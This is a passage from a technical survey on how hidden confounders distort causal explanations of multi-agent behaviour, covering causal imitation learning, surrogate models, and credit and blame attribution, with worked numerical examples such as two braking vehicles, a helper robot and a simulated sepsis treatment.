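Jaques and colleagues stress the need to condition on the agent's memory as well as its current view. Suppose vehicle 2 takes two readings and brakes if either is positive. Among approaches in which its latest reading is clear, it brakes 50% of the time if vehicle 1 brakes and 11% of the time otherwise, because vehicle 1's braking is evidence that the earlier reading was positive. The false gap is again 39 points. Like the roadside camera, the latest reading is an imperfect record of the hazard.

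The researchers could rule out hidden confounders because they had built every model and could store all its inputs. They also had the influencing agent act first within each step, so influence could run in only one direction. In a later experiment, the agents had no access to each other's policies, and each learned to predict the others from their observed actions. In that design, conditioning on the influencer's own view is enough to block the common causes. Schulte and Poupart's result suggests this remedy, since the influencer acted on that view. The predictions were less accurate for agents out of sight, so an agent earned the bonus only for influencing agents it could see.

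One of their agents did influence another. In Cleanup, a game where agents collect apples, the first agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. When it set off towards an apple that the second agent couldn't see, the second agent changed its plans. As with the vehicles, a hidden object led to both movements, but here the second agent learned about the object from the first agent's movement. Stopping the first agent would have changed what the second one did, which is not true of the vehicles.

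Empowerment, a related idea, is how much an agent can affect what happens next. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) has each agent maximize control over its own future and treats the other agents as interference instead of targets. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses empowerment to explain trained teams. Its method processes the agents' simultaneous actions one at a time, in varying orders. After each action, it measures how much more certain the remaining agents have become about what to do and credits that change to the agent that just acted.

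The method excludes a common cause by holding fixed the full state just before the action and then setting the action from outside. A hazard present both before and after vehicle 1 brakes can't account for a change between those two moments. Vehicle 2's probabilities don't change, so vehicle 1 scores zero. The method assumes that the agents observe the full state. According to the paper, the scores may be less accurate under partial observability because teammates can't respond to effects they can't see.

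A high score doesn't mean that one agent helped another. In a game of tag, approaching predators made the prey more certain about what to do (presumably flee), while its expected reward fell.

### Reading a copy instead of the agent

An explainer without access to the agents' policies may fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that reproduces the logged actions and that people then interpret in place of the agent. Engineers use the same procedure, called behavioural cloning, to make robots imitate human experts. They also study when a copy trained on a log will perform as well as the original once it is in control.

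The best possible surrogate for vehicle 2 learned from the brake log brakes 82% of the time when vehicle 1 brakes and 18% of the time when it doesn't. A reader of this surrogate would conclude that vehicle 2 mostly follows vehicle 1. If the surrogate drove the vehicle, it would brake for 75.6% of hazards (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18), while the real vehicle brakes for 90%.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when this kind of loss is avoidable. They use a structural causal model in which some variables are missing from the log. An expert takes an action X, which affects an unrecorded reward Y. The imitator may use certain recorded variables that X does not affect. The analyst has a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The expert's performance is imitable if the log determines a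 policy that gives Y the same distribution as the expert does, in every model that fits the diagram.

Their test is called the π-backdoor criterion. A set of variables Z satisfies it if and only if:

- every variable in Z is one the imitator is allowed to use, and
- Z d-separates X from Y in the diagram after all arrows leading out of X have been deleted.

A set of variables Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. A variable is a collider on a path if two of the path's arrows point into it. A collider blocks the path unless Z includes it or something it affects. Any other variable along the path blocks it only if that variable is in Z.

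Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable exactly when such a set exists. The imitator then only needs to copy how often the expert takes each action for each value of Z. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) show in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that finding the set does not require a search. It is enough to test the set of all permitted variables that directly or indirectly cause X or Y, because if that set fails, every other permitted set fails too.

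Suppose vehicle 2's reward depends on whether it brakes for hazards. The hazard then connects vehicle 2's braking to its reward along the path braking ← reading ← hazard → reward. Recording vehicle 2's reading blocks this path, but recording vehicle 1's braking can't, because vehicle 1's braking is not on the path.

### The tail light that the drone didn't film

Drones flying over a motorway record the speeds and positions of cars, summarized as Z. The driver behind also watches the tail light L of the car in front, which the recordings leave out. Zhang and colleagues simplify this example by making each variable 0 or 1. L matches Z in half of cases, at random. The right action is 1 when Z and L match and 0 when they differ. The expert driver always takes the right action and receives a reward of 1.

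In the recordings, the expert's action is 1 half the time for either value of Z. A perfect clone therefore chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and gets an average reward of 0.5. The path action ← light → reward is open, and the clone observes no variable that could block it. The clone is also misleading as an explanation, because it makes the driver appear to act at random and ignore the car in front, when the driver actually follows a fixed rule that uses both Z and the light.

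Using more recorded variables, including other agents' actions, can make an imitator worse. In another test, adapted from real drone recordings, the log also recorded the braking of a car on the left. That braking depended on the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. This made the left car's braking a collider, so using it as an input opened a path from the expert's action to the reward. The imitator that left it out almost reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards, with an L1 distance (the summed absolute difference) of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 for the imitator that used everything in the log.

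Failing the criterion means that the imitator would fail in at least one system consistent with the diagram. It may still succeed in the actual system, and the surrogate may still be useful in some situations. Jamshidi and colleagues give the example of drivers who adjust to a speed limit that is missing from the data. An imitator would learn an average speed, too fast for winding roads and too slow for motorways. In heavy traffic, though, the speed limit doesn't affect how the drivers behave, so the imitator would match them. When such exceptions are taken into account, deciding whether imitation is possible becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

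### Good imitation for the wrong reasons

A surrogate can perform like an agent and still misdescribe how it makes decisions, so imitation alone can't show that an explanation is faithful. Suppose the log contains the hazard but not vehicle 2's sensor reading. The surrogate brakes for 90% of hazards and on 10% of clear roads, exactly like the vehicle. But it describes a vehicle that sees the hazard and then makes random mistakes, while the real one never has access to the hazard and always brakes according to its sensor reading.

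Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example where the criterion fails but the particular frequencies in the log still make imitation possible. The demonstrator's action varies with a hidden factor, yet an imitator that always takes the same action gets the same distribution of rewards as the demonstrator does.

In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021) extend the criterion to agents that act several times in a row. For each action, they redraw the diagram as if the imitator were already making all the later decisions. The action passes if a set of earlier recorded variables separates it from the reward, as before, or if it no longer affects the reward. Imitation is possible exactly when every action passes. Under the second condition, a later action can make up for an earlier mistake, so the surrogate can reach the right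 outcome with a wrong account of the first step.

They use a car horn to show how overlapping information can help. The driver hears the horn, but the cameras don't record it. If the horn depends only on the cars in front, behind and to the side, and cameras film all three, an imitator can work out when it would have sounded. Without the side camera, no policy in their example scores above 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

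These examples are built to make ignoring a hidden confounder as damaging as possible. When Kumor and colleagues also drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams, the errors were typically small. In one diagram, only the sequential criterion found the right inputs, and its average error in the expected reward was 0.04%, compared with 0.26% for an imitator that used every available variable.

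### The ant, the wind and the compass

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested these ideas on simulated robots that need hundreds of steps to get through a maze. In the main example, an ant-like robot walks through the maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert controlling the robot knows which way it is facing, but the imitator doesn't and instead has a compass that responds to both the robot's orientation and the wind.

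The compass is a collider, and the expert doesn't use it. The wind blows in a consistent pattern during training, so an imitator may learn that the expert turns right whenever the compass points east. When the wind changes, the imitator steers into walls. Someone examining this imitator would find that its actions depend on the compass and might wrongly conclude that the expert's do too.

To address this, they use the causal diagram to work out which variables to leave out. The full calculation is impractical over a thousand steps, so they assume that influences last only a few steps and that the causal structure stays the same throughout. They can then solve the problem for a short window and slide that window along the run. They combined this approach with four learning methods and compared each with its ordinary version, which used every recorded variable. The four included plain cloning,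 as well as SQIL and IQ-Learn, which learn a value for each action and also practise in the environment. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Task | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
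| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

In the ant mazes, learned policies that left out the compass often succeeded, while those that used it never did. The humanoid robot faced hidden earth tremors and had a misleading vibration sensor. The last row is weak evidence, since even the expert rarely reached the goal and the differences are within the margin of error.

During training, when the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, the ordinary methods performed about as well as the causal versions and sometimes better, because the compass helped to predict the expert. Their performance collapsed only when the pattern changed. Checking a surrogate on held-out parts of the same log doesn't test it under such a change, so a high score there can't rule out a hidden confounder.

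The table gives two more reasons not to judge an explanation by how well a surrogate imitates the expert. Causal cloning used the right inputs in every maze, yet it fell from 89% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze to 31% in the medium humanoid maze. Tagor and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate until the robot is somewhere the demonstrations never covered. Poor imitation is therefore a reason to doubt a surrogate's account of a policy, but it can have causes other than a wrong account. Causal SQIL, meanwhile, beat the expert in the medium ant maze without access to the robot's orientation, which the expert relied on, so a successful surrogate may not get through the maze the way the expert does.

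All of this depends on knowing the causal diagram. An analyst who doesn't know that wind affects the compass, for example, has no reason to leave the compass out.

### What the expert saw and what nobody saw

Wind and orientation are different kinds of hidden factor, because the expert knew the orientation but not the wind. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats the two kinds separately. In its example, airline staff set ticket prices using their knowledge of seasons and events that the data omit. Changes in operating costs also affect the final prices, but the staff don't know those costs when they choose a profit margin.

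An imitator should try to infer what the staff knew, because they used it in their reasoning, and remove the effect of the costs, which played no part in that reasoning. Past records can help with both tasks, in different ways.

Written as an equation, the recorded action at time t is

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

where π is the expert's policy, sₜ is the recorded state, uₜ is what only the expert knows, and εₜ is noise that nobody knows. The noise also affects the state, so the two are correlated. The best an imitator can do is to learn the expert's average intended action given the recorded history hₜ. Ordinary cloning learns this plus the average noise given the history, which is generally not zero.

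Suppose the state is z + ε, where z depends only on events long past and ε is recent noise with the same variance. The expert intends an action equal to the state, but the same noise is added again, so the recorded action is the state plus ε. Regressing the recorded action on the state gives a slope of 1.5, which makes the expert seem to react 50% more strongly than it does. Using only the variation due to z gives the correct slope of 1, because when z is one unit higher, the state and the action are both one unit higher on average.

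A variable used like z is called an instrument. It has to predict the state, be independent of the noise, and affect the action only through the policy's inputs. Shao and colleagues use the history up to k steps earlier, hₜ₋ₖ, on the assumption that noise k steps apart is independent. They then look for a policy π̂ whose errors average zero given that older history:

E[ aₜ − π̂(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ ] = 0

The policy takes the history as its input, so it can also pick up clues about the season.

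The experiments used a simulated ticket market and three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed known only to the expert. Each imitator learned from 40 runs of 500 steps. The new method scored highest in all four environments, followed by a method that corrected for the noise but ignored the expert's private knowledge. In the ticket market, cloning did little better than random, and giving it the history without correcting for the noise hardly helped. The new method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, because older history predicts the present less well. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the new method's score in the ticket market was close to that of the second-best method.

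The method helps with explanation by giving a less distorted estimate of how the expert responds to recorded information. It does not recover what the expert privately knew, so it can't establish that a particular price was high because of a festival. It also depends on assumptions that may be impossible to check from a log. The noise has to be added to the action, which Shao and colleagues consider unrealistic in much of healthcare, and the analyst has to know roughly how long the noise lasts.

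### When everything is on record and the learner still picks the wrong cause

A surrogate can also go wrong when no relevant variable is missing from its inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the logged actions very well but is useless on the road, because the light stays off until the network brakes. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered up, learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

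Those images contain everything the driver reacted to, so the learner could find the correct policy from them. Causal confusion therefore differs from the tail light case, where no choice among the recorded variables could have worked, though recording the missing light would help the imitator. In this case, the problem arose because the images included an extra light on the dashboard.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. In the video game Pong, the network with this extra information predicted held-out expert actions better but scored fewer points. They also point to results by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving simulator. A network that knew the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had roughly twice as many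 collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

Their solution is to train a single network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then find the subset that works, either by letting the network act with different subsets and comparing the rewards or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Comparing rewards took tens of episodes in the two simpler control tasks. In Pong, the chosen subset kept the ball and the paddles and dropped the digit that displayed the previous action. The resulting policy played better and also explained the expert's behaviour better.

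An explainer with only a log can't run such trials. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires choosing the state in which a run starts, though it doesn't need the expert or a reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) can work from recorded demonstrations alone because it assumes that the misleading variable is the expert's previous action.

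## How do hidden factors distort credit and blame for a shared outcome?

People who judge agents by results want to know whether an agent helped, not only why it acted. When a team shares one outcome, such as a finished repair or a recovered patient, an analyst has to compare what happened with what would have happened if one member had acted differently. A hidden factor can distort this comparison so much that a member who deserves credit is blamed instead.

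### A helper that looks harmful

Suppose one robot can help another with its tasks, half of which are hard and half easy. The helper can tell which is which, and it helps with 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones. The log records whether the helper helped and whether the task succeeded, but not how hard the task was.

| | Share of all tasks, helped | Share of all tasks, not helped | Success with help | Success without help |
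|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Easy | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Help raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on hard tasks and by 5 on easy ones. But the log mixes the two kinds of task:

- With help: (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.95) / 0.50 = 0.59
- Without help: (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.90) / 0.50 = 0.78

Help raises the success rate by 12.5 points, although the log makes it appear to lower the rate by 19 points. If the helper assisted with every task, the success rate would be 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725. If it never assisted, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60. Help looks harmful in the log because 80% of the helped tasks are hard, compared with 20% of the others. Without a record of difficulty, analysts can at best use the log to put bounds on the helper's effect.

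The reversal happens only because the helper can judge how difficult a task is, and the log doesn't record difficulty. A helper that couldn't judge difficulty and assisted with a random half of the tasks would produce a log with the correct figures, 0.725 and 0.60, but the team would succeed in slightly fewer tasks, 66.25% instead of 68.5%. So giving an agent better information can improve its work while making its log more misleading.

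### Replaying an episode

These figures are averages over many tasks, but blame usually concerns a single failure. To study single episodes, one can use the structural causal model that Triantafyllou and colleagues build from a Dec-POMDP. It has four kinds of equation, each with its own function g and noise term:

- State: Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, noise)
- Observations: Oₜ = g(Sₜ, noise)
- Agent i's information state: Iᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Oᵢ,ₜ, noise)
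- Agent i's action: Aᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ, noise)

All the randomness is in the noise, so a full set of noise values produces exactly one episode. When the analyst replays that episode with the same noise values but one action changed, the other agents can act differently only if the change reaches their information states.

### Why blame depends on what each agent could see

The vehicle example used a simple test of whether the outcome would have occurred without the action. A widely used refinement by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl lets the analyst keep some other actions as they actually happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that both tests can give the wrong answer when agents react to each other.

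In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, but it works only against poison in the same drink. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the analyst holds the poisoning of the wine fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the Halpern–Pearl definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

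The simple test handles that case correctly but fails in another. An assassin poisons the victim's water at the first opportunity, and would have poisoned it at the second if it had still been clean. Preventing the death requires changing what the assassin does on both occasions. The test therefore counts the decision not to add poison the second time as part of the cause of death.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition starts from a minimal set of actions that, if changed together, would have prevented the outcome. In the first example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the set excludes the bodyguard's choice. An action in the set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information state in the altered episode. Otherwise, it is only a contingency, a condition under which the analyst assesses the cause. In the second example, the first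 poisoning is the cause, under the contingency that the assassin doesn't try again.

The definition gives a different answer if the assassin poisoned the wine without seeing where the antidote went. Putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is also a cause. The recorded events are the same in both versions: the bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. An investigator who doesn't know what the assassin saw cannot tell whether the bodyguard's choice contributed to the death.

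Knowing each agent's information state does not settle every question of blame. After the collision between the two vehicles, we can already infer each vehicle's sensor reading from its braking, so recording the readings would not show whose sensor was wrong.

### From causes to degrees of responsibility

A measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern uses the causes of an outcome to assign each agent a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. For each cause, it divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest of these fractions.

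Oddly, this makes the assassin who would have tried again less responsible than one who would have tried only once. The first gets 1/2, because the cause contains one action and the contingency another, and the second gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of the total, so that readiness to repeat a harmful act no longer reduces the agent's responsibility. They also replace the highest fraction with a weighted average over all the causes.

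The researchers tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, the players see a prize card and each play one card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. The two agents under study formed one team, and the researchers treated their opponents as part of the environment. An agent's information state included its hand, the current prize and whether its team was ahead, but not which cards the others had already played. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers analysed 50 games that the agents failed to win.

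With N = 6, the two agents make 12 moves between them. In at least half of those games, the Halpern–Pearl definition included two or more moves in a cause even though the agent's information state would have been different, and the simple test included three or more such moves. Correcting these cases changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined total of 50% to 112% in the most affected games, depending on the measure.

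The experiment shows how often the definitions disagree, but it can't show which one is right, because the researchers count errors by a standard that their own definition satisfies. In one five-round draw, they found 19 combinations of changes that would have won the game. Most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as they included more details of these combinations in the measure. The researchers knew the policies and every noise value, so hidden factors played no part in these results.

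### Several models can fit the same log

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the noise values, and usually nobody knows the equations either. The choice of equations creates a problem even without a hidden confounder.

Suppose the log does record difficulty, and consider only the hard tasks. They succeed 50% of the time with help and 30% of the time without it. One of them failed although the helper assisted. Would it have succeeded without help? To answer, one has to know how a task's luck with help relates to its luck without help. Give each task a random number U between 0 and 1, and let it succeed with help if U is below 0.50. There are several ways to complete the model:

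| When the task succeeds without help | Failed with help, would have succeeded alone | Succeeded with help, would have failed alone |
|---|---|---|
| U is below 0.30 | 0% | 40% |
| A separate random number is below 0.30 | 30% | 70% |
| U is above 0.70 | 60% | 100% |

All three models reproduce the success rates of 50% and 30%. In one of them the helper never causes a failure, while in another it causes 60% of the failures that occur when it helps. Even a randomised experiment couldn't distinguish the models, because the same attempt can't take place both with and without help.

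Researchers get a single answer by restricting the equations they allow. Triantafyllou and colleagues use Gumbel-Max models in their Goofspiel experiment. In these models, each possible next state's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. Choosing the next state this way reproduces the original probabilities exactly. A replay keeps the same random numbers but uses the new probabilities.

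Gumbel-Max models have a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome of a replay can change from x to y only if the change in the action makes y more likely relative to x. Removing help from a hard task raises the probability of failure from 0.50 to 0.70 and lowers the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.30. A hard task that failed with help would therefore also fail without it, as in the table's top row.

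*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes noise monotonicity. The analyst orders each variable's possible values and gives the variable a single noise number. Raising that number must never move the variable down the order, whatever the values of its causes. When the only possible values are success and failure, this assumption also produces the top row. With three or more values, the two assumptions can give different answers, and the answer under noise monotonicity can depend on the chosen order.

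Either assumption can match any set of observed probabilities, so no log can refute it. For hard tasks, both imply that help never turns a success into a failure. This is plausible for a careful helper, but a clumsy one may rescue many tasks and still ruin a few that would have succeeded. Adopting the top row means assuming that this never happens.

Even when investigators agree on a class of models, they have to infer the noise values from the episode. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) tested this on the card games Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, using Gumbel-Max models. They drew ten sets of noise values consistent with each recorded game, calculated the agents' responsibility under each set and averaged the results.

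When the noise values were known, Triantafyllou and Radanovic's search method almost always found the exact degrees of responsibility. In ten-card Euchre, it needed at most 420,000 simulated steps, whereas an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. When the noise values had to be inferred, the largest error for either agent was at most 0.25 in over 75% of runs, but 0.25 is a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. In the best case, nine-card Goofspiel, the largest error was at most 0.15 in 86% of runs. Triantafyllou and Radanovic conclude that unlimited computing power would not always remove such errors, because the recorded game may not contain enough information about the noise.

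### What independent noise rules out

All these models also assume that their noise terms are independent. In the helper example, this means that the randomness in the decision to help is unrelated to the randomness in the task's result. That is reasonable if the model includes task difficulty as a variable. If it doesn't, difficulty becomes part of the noise in both equations, making help more likely and success less likely, so the two noise terms are correlated. Assuming independent noise therefore amounts to assuming that no unrecorded factor influences two of the model's variables.

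The assumption rules out gaps in the analyst's model, including some omitted factors that no agent responds to. For example, a patient's undiagnosed illness could slow recovery at every step, which would link the noise at one step to the noise at the next. The assumption does not limit what the agents fail to see, which the observation equations already describe.

If this assumption is wrong, the error in assigning blame can be large. Suppose an analyst has only the helper's original log, which omits difficulty, and assumes independent and monotonic noise. In the analyst's model, a task succeeds with help if U is below 0.59 and without help if U is below 0.78. Of the 41% of helped tasks that fail, those with U between 0.59 and 0.78 would therefore have succeeded alone. They make up 0.19 / 0.41, or 46%, of the failures. When the model includes difficulty and still assumes monotonic noise,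 the figure is 0%. The analyst would blame the helper for nearly half of the failures it was involved in, although it caused none of them.

### Splitting an effect between agents and the world

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) use such models to explain how a different action would have changed an outcome. Their main example simulates treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment in each round, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

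In one failed case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. The model gives an 82% chance that treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had instead ordered vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The different treatment would have changed the patient's condition directly, and it would also have changed what the clinician and the AI did later. The paper separates these contributions using three outcomes:

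- Y is the outcome that occurred.
- Yₐ is the outcome if the action is replaced by a and everything afterwards responds.
- Y_I is the outcome if the original action stays but all later actions are the ones the agents would have taken after a.

The total effect is the effect through the agents' later actions minus a "reverse state-specific effect", which is the change from letting the patient's state respond as well to leaving it as it was:

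E[Yₐ] − Y = ( E[Y_I] − Y ) − ( E[Y_I] − E[Yₐ] )

E is the average over all noise values consistent with the recorded episode. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, then Y is 0, E[Y_I] is about 0.374 and E[Yₐ] is about 0.82. Therefore, 0.374 of the total effect of 0.82 comes through later actions and 0.446 through the patient's state.

The formula always balances because E[Y_I] appears twice and cancels out, so the balance is no evidence that the 0.374 and the 0.446 are accurate. When the two routes work only in combination, the split also depends on which one the formula changes first. Suppose a repair succeeds only if one robot brings the right part and another uses the matching tool. In the recorded attempt, the first robot brought the wrong part and the second chose a tool to match it. If the first had brought the right part, the second would have chosen the right tool and the repair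 would have succeeded, but neither change would have been enough alone. The formula changes the agents' later actions first, so it attributes 0 to them and the whole effect of 1 to the state. Changing the state first would reverse this result. Likewise, the 0.446 in the sepsis case includes any benefit that depended on both a better patient state and different later treatment.

Next, the paper uses Shapley values to divide among the agents the effect that passes through their later actions. For each subset of agents, it calculates an agent-specific effect, which is the effect if only those agents respond to the change and the others repeat their recorded actions. In the sepsis case, the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for 19.1%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who had no way to predict the AI's responses could reasonably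 receive 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it. An agent's limited view can therefore reduce its blame even though its action had the same effect.

They also tested the method on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. The clinician's share fell as the clinician became more likely to accept the AI's recommendations. It reached zero when the clinician accepted all of them, as it should for an agent that never decides anything. Without Shapley values, the sum of the two agents' separate effects differed from their combined effect by as much as 95%.

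An agent can also get a score of zero even though it influenced what the others did. In a second experiment, a language model planner instructed two agents that collected and delivered objects. When the researchers made one of these agents pick up a different object, the planner sent that agent to a different destination. The planner still received no share of the effect, because the method sets the other agents' actions directly and instructions alone don't move objects. This would be a serious limitation when assigning blame within teams of language models, where one agent's only job may be to instruct the others.

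### Does the sepsis model contain a hidden patient variable?

In the formal model behind the 0.82 figure, the clinician's policy and the AI's policy both take the full patient state as input, the analyst has the same state, and the noise terms are independent. The paper cites earlier work for the simulator's details and doesn't specify whether the simulator withholds any variable from either policy. The sepsis result therefore can't show how well the method handles partial observability or hidden confounding.

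Triantafyllou and colleagues checked how much their results depended on noise monotonicity. They repeated the sepsis experiments with five other randomly chosen orders of the variables' values and reached similar conclusions, but they still assumed independent noise. In a real hospital, a clinician may choose a treatment partly because of something the records omit, such as how the patient looks. This would violate the independence assumption, just as the missing difficulty does for the helper. For cases where the assumptions fail, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest calculating bounds on the effects instead of single numbers.

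### Randomising agents in a simulator

Someone who can run the agents again can get around the missing variable by flipping a coin to decide whether the helper assists. Hard and easy tasks then get help equally often, and the success rates are the correct 0.725 and 0.60, even if nobody records difficulty. If the reruns use a simulator, it has to include the difference between hard and easy tasks. Otherwise, the results may be wrong for the real system even though they are right for the simulator.

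*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents EMAI, a method that counts an agent as important at a given moment if the team's reward changes a lot when that agent acts at random. Testing every combination of agents and moments would take too long, so EMAI trains a second set of agents to decide whose actions to randomise. They learn to randomise as many actions as possible while keeping the team's reward close to its usual level. The less often they randomise an agent's actions, the more important that agent is. The method needs to query the original agents' actions, but not to inspect their networks.

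Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. In each task, they randomised the actions of the agent each method ranked highest, then divided the change in reward by the change from randomising an agent picked by chance. EMAI's scores were 11% to 118% higher than those of three other methods. In the largest battle, with 27 agents, the other methods did about as well as chance or worse. The test favours EMAI somewhat, because it measures the same kind of disruption that EMAI learns to predict. But in all seven tasks, adding noise to the observations of EMAI's top-ranked agent also lowered the reward more than doing the same to the other methods' top-ranked agents.

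Importance in this sense isn't the same as the benefit of an action. The helper succeeds in 68.5% of tasks under its normal policy and would succeed in 66.25% if it helped at random half the time. Randomising its choice therefore lowers the success rate by only 2.25 points, even though help itself raises it by 12.5. The random version still helps with many tasks, so the comparison measures only the helper's skill in choosing when to help. EMAI also measures the size of the change in reward and not its direction, so an agent that harms the team can rank as high as one the team depends on.

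### Running the comparison in a model of the log

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) also replaces agents with a random policy, but first fits a causal model to recorded states, actions and rewards. It then estimates how the other agents and the environment would have responded to the replacement. An agent's score is the actual outcome minus the average outcome with the replacement, and Shapley values can adjust the scores for interactions between agents.

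The helper's credit is its actual success rate of 0.685 minus the success rate with the replacement. This credit depends heavily on where these replacement episodes take place. The table compares a simulator that includes difficulty with a model that omits it and is fitted to the helper's log.

| Replacement for the helper | Success in the simulator | Success in the fitted model | Credit from the simulator | Credit from the fitted model |
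|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps at random half the time | 0.6625 | 0.685 | +0.0225 | 0 |
| Never helps | 0.60 | 0.78 | +0.085 | −0.095 |
| Always helps | 0.725 | 0.59 | −0.04 | +0.095 |

Compared with a robot that never helps, the helper gains the team 8.5 points in the simulator, but the fitted model attributes a loss of 9.5 points to it. The fitted model's result in the last row is just as misleading. In the simulator, the team would do better if the robot helped more often, but the fitted model implies that it should help less often.

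Weinberg describes the replacement episodes as running in the learned causal model. A later passage on computing time attributes much of the method's speed to efficient "episode simulation", but doesn't specify whether the learned model or the original environment produced the episodes. If the environment produced them, hidden factors would remain in place during the comparison, as they do in EMAI. If the learned model produced them, any confounding in the log would carry over into the scores.

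Weinberg tested MACIE on 90 episodes from four tasks with two or three agents each. The scores varied by less than 0.05 across repeated runs, but this doesn't show that they are accurate, because the helper's false loss would be just as repeatable. In a grid navigation task, the more skilled agent scored higher (5.33 compared with 4.87), which is better evidence of accuracy.

The paper contradicts itself about other results, which makes them hard to interpret. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the scores ranged from −6.6 to −10.5. The paper first says that negative scores mean random actions would have done better, but later describes the same amounts as improvements due to the agents. It also reports negative scores for all three traffic lights in another task, then calls them positive in the discussion.

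MACIE also measures how closely agents are connected, using the mutual information between their actions after accounting for their common causes in the learned graph. That graph can't include a common cause that is missing from the data. For the two vehicles and their brake log, the measure would again be 0.32 bits, which would wrongly indicate a link between vehicles that ignore each other.

Weinberg lists weak agent policies, small tests, random environments and the accuracy of the causal model as limitations, but not unrecorded common causes. This omission may not have affected the four tests, where the data included the recorded state, but it matters for anyone who applies the method to logs from a real system. Weinberg proposes replacing an inaccurate model with a more flexible one that fits the data better, but the model in which the helper is to blame already fits its log perfectly.

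## What do explanations miss when agents react to things out of sight?

The helper in the last example knew how hard each task was, but its log didn't record that. Agents can also react to things they haven't observed, by treating another agent's behaviour as evidence of them. A driver may brake because the cars in the next lane are braking and the driver assumes something is ahead. An explanation based on the visible traffic can then be accurate but leave out what everybody is braking for.

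### A car behind a building

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) includes a driving simulation in which one vehicle reacts to another it can't see. Vehicle 0 approaches a crossroads on a side road and wants to turn right. A building blocks its view to the left. Vehicle 1 approaches from the right on the main road and stops, even though it has priority. Vehicle 0 infers that vehicle 1 is giving way to a car behind the building, so it stops too. The hidden car, vehicle 2, then comes into view and crosses the junction.

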